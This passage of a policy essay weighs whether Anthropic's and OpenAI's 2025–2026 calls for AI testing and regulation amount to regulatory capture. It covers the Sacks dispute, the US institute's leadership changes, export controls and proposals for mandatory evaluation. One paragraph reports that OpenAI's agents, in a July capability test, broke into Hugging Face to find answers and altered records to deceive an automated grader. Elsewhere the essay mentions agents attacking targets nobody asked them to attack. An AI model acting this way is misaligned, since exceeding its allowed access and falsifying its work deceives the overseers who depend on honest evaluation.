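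Sacks replied on X to Clark's essay, saying that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Sacks said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Clark's essay was not about state law, and The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* traced the dispute to Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53.

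Clark called the attack perplexing and told Bloomberg that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. He said the company had backed a state law only because Congress had not acted, and that it would prefer one federal standard. He argued that simple rules, with thresholds to protect startups, could help everyone. He compared them to the labels on food and medicine, and thought they might prevent a restrictive reaction like the one that had held back nuclear power.

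In a statement a week later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out that SB 53 spared companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and said that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups because they were among its most important customers. That is a good answer for startups that build products on Anthropic's models, but a weaker one for startups that train competing models, which are the ones an incumbent would want to keep out.

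Sacks's charge meets only part of Carpenter and Moss's test. Anthropic lobbied for a law, which counts as action, but Sacks only inferred its intent. He also didn't show what the public needed from AI regulation or how SB 53 departed from it. His complaint is stronger if it concerns state AI bills in general, because an endorsement from a leading developer may encourage legislators in other states to write stricter ones. Even then, he was attacking state laws, not the federal institute, which his administration had chosen to keep.

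### The administration's turn toward testing

Anthropic's relations with the government got much worse in early 2026, for a different reason. After the company declined a Pentagon request for unrestricted use of its technology, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk" (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026)). The government usually reserves that label for foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Lawsuits followed, and other frontier developers made new deals with the government.

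Sacks gave up his White House role in March, and nobody had replaced him by July, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. He joined the President's council of science advisers. But Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Ryan Baasch of the White House's National Economic Council as carrying on his work, which included pressing for federal preemption of state AI laws.

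In April, Anthropic held back its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. About 40 organisations received access. Mitchell notes that the National Security Agency reportedly used it, although the agency is part of the Pentagon, which had labelled Anthropic a risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, planned to discuss the model with Amodei, as Boak and O'Brien reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026).

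By early May, the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The US institute's new testing agreements followed that month, and Trump's order on voluntary review came in June. Less than eight months after Sacks's post, the administration had adopted a form of the testing that Anthropic favoured. Sacks's departure may have made that easier, but Mythos is the better explanation, since it gave officials who disliked regulation a security reason to want to examine models early.

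### The June restrictions

A few days after Trump's order, Amazon told Bessent about safety problems its researchers had found in Anthropic's newer model, Fable 5. Lutnick then imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company took Fable and Mythos offline. Anthropic replied that other models, including some open-source ones, could do what the Amazon researchers had described. Amrith Ramkumar, a reporter who covered the dispute, told PBS that many cybersecurity experts who had seen the report thought the government had overreacted.

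The restrictions lasted nearly three weeks. Lutnick lifted them after saying that Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Personal relations helped start and end the dispute. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) blamed personality clashes, and a White House official complained that Anthropic communicated poorly. Afterward, a US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that Anthropic had realized it needed to be on the government's side.

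Axios described the export controls as "effectively creating a licensing regime" that might later reach other developers. Sacks's theory was that Anthropic wanted strict government control because it could cope with it better than its rivals could. When the government imposed the controls, Anthropic lost sales while its competitors kept theirs. This doesn't disprove the theory, because a strategy can backfire. But the controls came in a letter from a cabinet secretary, and a company looking for protection would want predictable rules that it had helped to write.

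### The "DMV for AI"

The charge returned in August 2026 on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. Gavin Baker, an investor, said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, reports that an Anthropic spokeswoman called the story "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks noted that Amodei himself had not directly denied it. Baker's account was second-hand at best, so it is poor evidence of what Anthropic intended.

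Amodei answered the wider accusation in a long post on X. He thought Silicon Valley libertarians saw all regulation as capture, while many other people saw it as a limit on corporate power. He considered both views too simple. He said Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed the leading developers and helped smaller ones, and he listed the exemptions in the laws it had supported. He also argued that AI concentrates economic power even without regulation, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing. He thought open models only partly reduce this concentration, because their users need computers too, but he said he wanted rules that accommodated these models.

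Sacks replied that any regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI". Americans associate the DMV (Department of Motor Vehicles), the state office that issues driving licences, with long queues. Models would wait for testing and approval, he wrote, while China accepted no such limits. Sacks said the disagreement was that Amodei thought frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while he and his allies thought it too powerful to centralise.

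Sacks's warning about queues would matter only if Congress made testing compulsory. By May 2026, 21 months after its first agreements, the institute had completed just over 40 evaluations, or about two a month. If a law required a test of every new frontier model and developers released four a month, 24 models would be waiting after a year at that rate. An institute with twice the capacity would have no backlog, so the length of the queue depends on the budget as well as the law.

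Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, defended regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. He argued that the public is better off with those rules, even though big chains probably comply more easily. He also pointed out that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labelling data and identifying AI-generated content. These are fair replies to the claim that any regulation destroys competition. But a restaurant costs far less to open than a frontier model does to train, and China's labelling laws don't require a model to pass a test before release.

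The capture charge better fit the limits on Chinese open models that the administration was considering in July. Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which competed well with leading American systems. According to NDTV, Sacks argued that regulation should focus on security risks and not protect American companies from foreign competition. A ban on a cheap substitute would fit Stigler's account of the favours industries seek. But it isn't clear that any American developer had asked for one, and Kimi K3 did raise security concerns. A test by the British and American institutes found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

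### Who has run the US institute since April

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the US institute, but replaced him with Chris Fall within days. This is the best evidence that ties to Anthropic became a liability.

| Head | Period | Earlier career | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collin Burns | Four days in April 2026 | OpenAI; Anthropic from December 2024 | The White House reportedly had him removed |
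| Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | Energy Department, Office of Naval Research, the non-profit research group MITRE | Resigned |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | From July 2026 | Dean of engineering at Purdue University, then NIST director | Still acting in November |

The government has never said publicly that Burns lost the job because of Anthropic. A Commerce official told Mitchell that the department was grateful to Burns but had decided to go in a different direction. The Washington Post reported that the White House acted after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, and MeriTalk repeated the account. In an August letter asking Lutnick for the reasons, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote that "many believe" the cause was hostility toward Burns's former employer (Khanna, 2026). Khanna, who opposes the administration, was only reporting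 a suspicion.

Officials could have sincerely worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic. His last employer made Mythos, the model the government most wanted to understand, and new officials normally have to stay out of decisions about a recent employer for a time. A director who couldn't take part in tests of Anthropic's models would have missed some of the institute's most important work. But Burns's employment was on his public LinkedIn profile, as MeriTalk noted, and the Commerce Department had selected him anyway. If the Post is right, parts of the government disagreed about whether his background was acceptable.

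The reports also point to Anthropic in particular. Burns had worked at OpenAI too, but no account gives that as a reason for his removal. An official worried about capture should have objected to both employers, since OpenAI had agreements with the institute and had asked for a licensing system in 2023, whereas an official angry with Anthropic over its dispute with the Pentagon would have objected only to Anthropic. The pattern is therefore more like a feud than a principled rule against hiring from the industry.

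Fall's short tenure shows that a background outside the companies didn't guarantee job security. He had spent most of his career in government, and he led talks with senior Anthropic executives to restore access to their models in June. He resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that his appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Khanna's letter cites press reports that the White House had forced out both Fall and Burns. Raman, whom NIST (2026) describes as a former dean of engineering, had been NIST's director for less than a month when he also took over the institute.

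Even one such dismissal can discourage recruits. A researcher who leaves a company for government usually gives up a higher salary, and may give up shares worth far more. After April 2026, a researcher at Anthropic also had to consider that the White House might end the job within a week. If the institute can't hire people who have built frontier models, it will have to rely more on what companies tell it. In McCarty's model, an agency in this position makes decisions closer to what the firms want. Excluding company staff to prevent capture could therefore make the institute easier for companies to influence.

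### Endorsements, allies and campaign money

The charge could also make a distrusted company's endorsement worse for the institute than no endorsement. Anthropic's support may reassure legislators who trust the company, but those who believe Sacks will look for a hidden benefit. In Congress, a single determined opponent can matter more than several mild supporters, as Cruz showed in 2024.

There is little sign that Anthropic's support has hurt the institute. The House Science Committee voted unanimously for Obernolte's bill while Anthropic's best models were offline, even though the company had endorsed his 2024 version. If Republicans on the committee held that support against the institute, it didn't show in their votes.

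The institute had also found defenders who did not depend on the companies. On 26 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the government had told the institute to stop publishing its findings (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) presented resuming publication as a way to keep America's competitive edge. Khanna's letter seven weeks later was mostly about Chinese models, a concern that lets a legislator defend the institute without having to answer for Anthropic. He complained that the institute had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in those models, although Trump's own AI Action Plan had told it to study them.

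The coalition of companies that signed the 2024 letter had weakened. Amazon had taken its concerns about a fellow signatory's model to a cabinet secretary. After Anthropic's models returned, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an independent, industry-led body to oversee frontier AI. He wanted it patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms police themselves under government supervision. Such a body would do much of the work that the institute already does. Neither event had much to do with the capture charge, however.

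The split is sharper in campaign funding. Leading the Future, the fund backed by Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic announced it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta paid for separate funds to influence state elections. These figures come from the organisations' own announcements early in the campaign, so they don't show what each side had spent by the November midterms. Federal Election Commission filings can't fully settle that either, because super PACs must name their donors but a non-profit such as Public First Action generally doesn't have to.

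Anthropic's gift makes the coalition behind the institute easier to attack. Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, helped organise the 2024 letters to Congress. Carson also co-founded Public First with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. A critic can now present Carson's support for the institute as something Anthropic paid for. His group was campaigning for the institute in July 2024, well before the gift, but few people will check the dates, and a legislator who already distrusts Anthropic has a new reason to ignore Carson's letters.

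The companies' election spending doesn't reflect a disagreement over the institute itself, though. OpenAI's president helped fund the campaign against strict regulation while OpenAI asked for a better-funded institute. Both sides can support an institute without regulatory powers, and this gives it some protection from the election fight. It would lose that protection if Congress gave it the power to block a model release.

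### Separating the charge from the other quarrels

Comparing Anthropic with two rivals helps to show which of its positions were costly.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked Congress for a permanent institute in 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Endorsed SB 53 before it became law | Yes | No | No |
| Received the "supply chain risk" label | Yes | No | No |
| Had to withdraw models after export controls in June 2026 | Yes | No | No |

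Support for the institute can't explain why the government treated Anthropic differently, because all three companies supported it. The comparison also can't separate the effect of SB 53 from that of the Pentagon dispute, since only Anthropic was involved in both. Timing helps a little, because Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 and Sacks attacked it in October, while the supply chain label, Burns's removal and the export controls all came after the Pentagon talks failed. The June restrictions also had a separate trigger, Amazon's report. A White House official told Axios that the restrictions had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute, though an official defending them had an incentive to say so.

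The harm attributable to the charge itself is therefore fairly small. It made Anthropic spend effort defending its motives, and it let critics of testing quickly dismiss a proposal without examining it, an effect Wallach said the word "capture" often has. It may also have made Burns's background look more suspicious, which would be the most serious cost if shown. A message in which an official cited regulatory capture as the reason for removing him would be good evidence, as would the removal of a director whose only company experience was at OpenAI or Google.

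The institute's other losses in 2026 look more like a struggle for control inside the government. In July, the White House left it out of Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of security flaws, although the Commerce Department took part. Khanna also cited reports that the institute had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the institute around the time Burns lost his job. They were Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Budd addressed his letter to the same two men.

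## The companies' calls for mandatory government testing in late 2026

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic asked Congress to make safety tests mandatory for the most capable AI models. Until then they had mostly backed an institute that they could stop cooperating with at any time. Stigler's theory can explain why a company would ask for binding rules on itself, but only if it expects the rules to hurt its rivals more. Whether that is true here depends on who would do the testing, what the testers could stop, and which firms the law would cover.

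### What the two companies asked for

Both companies had published plans in June. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed strengthening the US institute as the government's main body for frontier AI safety. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank that reviewed the plan, found that OpenAI had described the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors the plan relied on. Anthropic went further a week later. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

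On 9 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, urged Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wanted common tests, independent assessment and clear rules on reporting incidents. He also wanted the law to make developers watch for models that break out of their limits, and warn any organisation whose systems a model had entered. He wrote that governments should agree on "shared safety bars" for slowing or stopping development, but he did not ask for an agency that could order a company to stop.

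Three days later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement) and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the same access as its own employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek an understanding with China.

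Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competition law generally bars rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* says his second step includes an antitrust waiver. An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argues that uncertainty about antitrust law already discourages developers from cooperating on safety.

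On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. As Parekh (2026) explains in the newsletter post *AI*, government agencies, or private testers they license, would examine frontier models and could block a release or a training run inside the company. An agency could also stop a model that exceeded a set level of capability without matching safeguards. Parekh calls these two powers together "something close to a license to train".

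| | OpenAI (Lehane, 9 September) | Anthropic (Amodei, 30 November) |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory tests | Yes | Yes |
| Who tests | Independent assessors under federal standards, with the institute at NIST as the main federal body | Government agencies or private testers they license |
| Power to block a release | Not requested | Yes |
| Models used only inside the company | Developers must monitor for misbehaviour | Risk assessment, and a power to block training |
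| Waiting period before a model helps build its successor | Not requested | 60 to 90 days |
| Firms covered | The "handful" of best-funded developers | In the June plan, those above both a computing and a financial threshold |
| State laws | A national framework, with states acting until it exists | States may set stricter rules in most areas |

The thresholds Anthropic proposed in June would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's, but the financial thresholds exempt most start-ups. For example, a firm with little revenue that spent $100 million of its investors' money on one model would not be covered.

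OpenAI's position was less settled than Anthropic's. A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. Parekh points out that they named no government role or means of enforcement. OpenAI's head of global affairs had asked for a law in September, but Altman wrote in November as if the companies might manage without one.

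### The cartel argument

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that burdensome rules would strangle new companies and benefit Anthropic, a large and established firm. Sacks had made the same accusation a year earlier. How much new companies would have to spend on compliance depends on the exemptions for small developers. The antitrust waiver raises a different problem, because established firms can profit from slowing down together even if they don't shut anyone out.

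Suppose, with invented figures, that three developers each spend $20 billion a year on new models. If one cuts its spending by a quarter, it saves $5 billion but loses customers to rivals with better models. If all three agree to the same cut, each saves that amount and keeps its customers. Competition law exists partly to stop such agreements, so the waiver is the part of the September plan that most deserves suspicion. However, The American Conservative itself quotes Amodei as writing that the "most effective method of pacing" is regulation of all US frontier companies, which would have someone other than the companies set the limits.

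The companies would keep this gain only while nobody outside the agreement caught up. Amodei thinks US developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a blog post that mocks his essay. If a Chinese developer is nine months behind and the American leaders work at half speed for a year, the gap shrinks to three months, because the leaders make six months of progress while the Chinese developer makes twelve. A slowdown on its own would therefore hurt the leaders.

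Amodei's plan would limit that damage by holding back Chinese developers as well. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, he wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access from China to data centres, and act against distillation (training a model on a better model's outputs). Chinese companies make many of the cheap open-weight models that compete with Anthropic's, so this part of the plan comes closest to Stigler's idea that industries ask for action against substitutes. It also has an obvious security purpose, and Amodei has long argued that authoritarian states must not be first to build powerful AI.

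### Open models and the choice of threshold

The *Washington Examiner*'s *Anthropic Armageddon* makes open models its first complaint. It compares Amodei's plan to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that generic drugs never reach the market. Lehane had anticipated this objection. He wrote that most open models compete on cost and control, not at the frontier, and that safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name".

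Whether the *Examiner* is right depends on whether the threshold moves. In an August post on X, preserved by The Code, Amodei described a rule that would slow the very best models without constraining those catching up. Such a rule would not constrain an open model a year behind. In November he preferred fixed capability levels, which every developer eventually reaches. If open models are six to 12 months behind, a level set at today's frontier would cover them within a year. Publishers of open weights can't stop others from removing the safeguards, so they would struggle to show that their safeguards matched.

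There is a good safety argument for the fixed threshold, because the tenth model that can help someone build a biological weapon is as dangerous as the first. But Amodei has to choose between a rule that exempts followers, which will leave dangerous models on sale, and one that includes them, which will burden some of Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic.

Other critics thought the plan too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) calls for the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. These critics' version of the capture charge is that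 a company proposes moderate regulation to head off a ban. Olney gave the railroads similar advice. Amodei openly opposes a pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable", and the ban's supporters have little prospect of passing it while Trump is President.

### Who pays the evaluators

A limit on self-improvement is hard to check from outside the company. The New Indian Express points out that a satellite can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions. The scheme therefore depends on people inside the companies, and critics have questioned whose interests they would serve.

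The American Conservative alleges that METR has ties to Anthropic. The magazine acknowledges that METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy partly funds it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. But Karnofsky left the foundation before he joined Anthropic, so he was not approving its grants while he worked at Anthropic. The funding claim comes from a single magazine article written to argue a case, and it can be checked against the published records of METR and the foundation.

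Even if METR received the foundation's money, this would not show that it had softened a finding about Anthropic. METR's unflattering investigation of OpenAI's agents, published in August, shows that it will embarrass a developer, but OpenAI was Anthropic's main rival, so the investigation is weak evidence of how METR would treat Anthropic. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Their first critical report on Anthropic, or a long absence of one, will be better evidence of how METR treats the company than the foundation's grants are.

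The second alleged tie is more serious because the money comes directly from the company. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and will pay it $1 billion over five years. That would be $200 million a year, or 20 times the US institute's budget. If the report is right, Accenture would have a strong reason to keep Anthropic as a client. Company auditors have the same conflict of interest. A law could reduce it by having the regulator choose the evaluator or collect the fee.

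Amodei's comparison is with bank supervisors, who work alongside a bank's staff. Unlike METR and Accenture, those supervisors work for the government. Kwak's account of bank regulators suggests that even government employment doesn't fully protect against capture.

### What the companies have given up

The companies' defenders cite the incidents of 2026, the companies' delays, and how long the companies have been asking for rules. These are evidence of sincerity only to the extent that a company seeking protection would have been unlikely to act the same way.

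The incidents give the companies a reason for their request that has nothing to do with rivals. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to The American Conservative, the agents communicated through a shared software repository, together broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find answers, and then altered records of their work to deceive the automated grader. Fortune (2026) reported in July that staff at leading developers had signed a letter asking for tools to pace AI development, just after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Peter Wildeford, of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, told the magazine that many signatories wanted the option of slowing down later, not a pause. The breach shows that the danger is real, but not what either company wants, since an honest company would be alarmed by it and a cynical one could use it as an excuse.

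Anthropic's past requests for regulation are better evidence of sincerity than OpenAI's. Amodei asked for a testing and auditing regime in his Senate testimony (Amodei, 2023), more than three years before Anthropic sold shares and long before any model had broken out of a test. He can't have invented the idea to suit the events of 2026, although he could already have wanted protection from competition in 2023. OpenAI asked for licences in 2023 but later opposed binding rules. Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, although the company did not endorse it before it became law.

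He did admit that OpenAI was now supporting some bills it had declined to endorse before. The four California bills he endorsed, including one on standards for AI auditors, had already passed the legislature. Governor Newsom could still have vetoed them, so the endorsement had some value, but it came after most of the bargaining.

Anthropic's delays are the evidence that involved the largest sacrifice. The company moved the pretraining of its next model (the first and most expensive stage of training) from November to January. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay gives up nearly half of the lead. Anthropic also paused new general releases until it is better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker, which was not trying to make the company look good. Google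 released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, so it could benefit from the delay.

Some of the other sacrifices are smaller than they look. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for research on its successors, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects have continued during the delay and will recover part of the lost time. Amodei denied that a safety incident had caused the delay, but Anthropic also used the time to fix more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. Finding so many might have given it ordinary commercial reasons to want a delay. OpenAI paused training its most capable models in September after incidents that would have pushed any careful company to stop, so the pause is weaker evidence of its general views.

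Amodei's terms are better evidence against regulatory capture than his delays. He wants states to still be able to pass stricter laws and developers to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the new rules. A company that wanted regulation to protect it would have asked for the opposite, as OpenAI did in 2025.

### Share sales

The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that both companies were preparing to go public when they made their September proposals. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was already ahead in the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was claiming that its products could one day compete for $30 trillion in revenue. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition is dangerous,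 but objects to letting the companies police themselves.

An upcoming share sale could have given Amodei a reason to write the September essay. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions a cynical reading of the essay as a marketing ploy, since a warning that a product may be too powerful to control also advertises its power. Investors might also pay more for a company if they expect a law to keep competitors out, but they would pay less if they thought an official could halt its next model. The sale itself can't show which effect was larger.

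Investors' reaction to the second essay is no clearer. Anthropic's shares rose about 9% that day, according to a CNBC report cited in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*. The shares might have risen because investors thought the law would protect Anthropic, or because they didn't expect Congress to pass it. The shares had also fallen the week before, and one day's trading is weak evidence. The November essay counts against the simplest version of the marketing theory, since Anthropic had already sold its shares and could have kept quiet.

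### The White House's answer

Trump rejected the September proposal. The New Indian Express reports that within three days he had called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The article cites Stigler's theory in response. Amodei's plan would not bankrupt Anthropic, so Trump's question doesn't help distinguish the two explanations. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google DeepMind had endorsed the plan by then. They gave up little by doing so, as Google's releases that autumn suggest.

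On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Amodei credited it with encouraging steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But he also argued that a single company's retreat from a voluntary promise could endanger the public, InfoCom reports. In November, he told Congress that only a law would bring widespread compliance.

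However, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote in its 2026 blueprint for federal law that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Carson's group isn't a neutral source, because he also co-founded the non-profit that Anthropic funds, but the June export controls were a clear example of such intervention. Amodei now wants officials to follow a defined administrative process if they have the power to block a model, so that they can't make what he calls arbitrary, secretive decisions.

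The June controls give Anthropic a commercial reason to want regulation that the cartel argument doesn't account for. Anthropic would benefit from a law with published criteria and a right to respond, even if the law were strict. The public and Anthropic's competitors would benefit too, so this reason doesn't depend on shutting anyone out.

By December, Congress had moved partway toward the companies' requests but had not passed a bill. In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI developers, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters). Amodei asked for the government to have that blocking power but opposes a broad override of state laws. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a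 comprehensive bill for the new Congress. Trump could veto it.

The election makes Amodei's second request a stronger signal than his first. In September, the President and Congress seemed unlikely to pass the law he wanted, so he risked little by asking for it. By 30 November, Anthropic was more likely to have to live with the result, and he had made the request stricter and more detailed. But Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found a "chilly reception" for his proposals outside Anthropic, so other developers were less keen on a binding version than on the general idea.

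### Applying the three-part test

Carpenter and Moss's test begins with a model of the public interest. One possible model is that the public needs testers who are independent of the developers and can see dangerous AI systems before anyone uses them and stop them, under rules that don't burden firms whose systems pose little danger. This model would be wrong if outside testers never found anything the developers had missed.

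Amodei's proposal satisfies more of this model than Lehane's does, because it includes the power to stop an AI model and covers AI models that a company never sells. Neither writer has settled who will choose and pay the testers, and the testers' independence depends on this. Lehane's version would give the US institute a larger role but leave the final decision to companies, which fits corrosive capture better than anything in Amodei's does. Lehane's version still goes well beyond what OpenAI asked for in 2025, which was for the testing itself to remain voluntary.

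The second part of the test, a shift in policy away from the public interest, can't yet be met because Congress has enacted none of the proposals. Nobody can yet measure their harm to the public or tell whether start-ups have left the market because of them, so calling them regulatory capture is a prediction. The third part, industry action and intent, is half met because the companies have acted publicly but their intent is disputed.

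How a bill is drafted in 2027 would be better evidence about capture than the essays. Officials might license testers that the companies already pay, or write a fixed threshold that soon covers open models while the largest companies negotiate exemptions. A company that publicly called for a government power to block its models might privately ask legislators to remove that power, or support a bill that drops it but still overrides state laws. The companies' letters and proposed amendments would show this, as the early drafts of SB 1047 and the companies' objections to them did.

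One part of Amodei's programme could become law much sooner. He has endorsed three bills that would tighten export restrictions on advanced technology such as AI chips, and in early December legislators were negotiating to include them in the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times. If they succeed and the rest of his programme fails, Anthropic will have obtained the measures that hold back its Chinese competitors without the ones that restrain Anthropic. That would look like capture if judged only by who gained, but Amodei asked for both sets of measures, and legislators had their own security reasons to pass the first.
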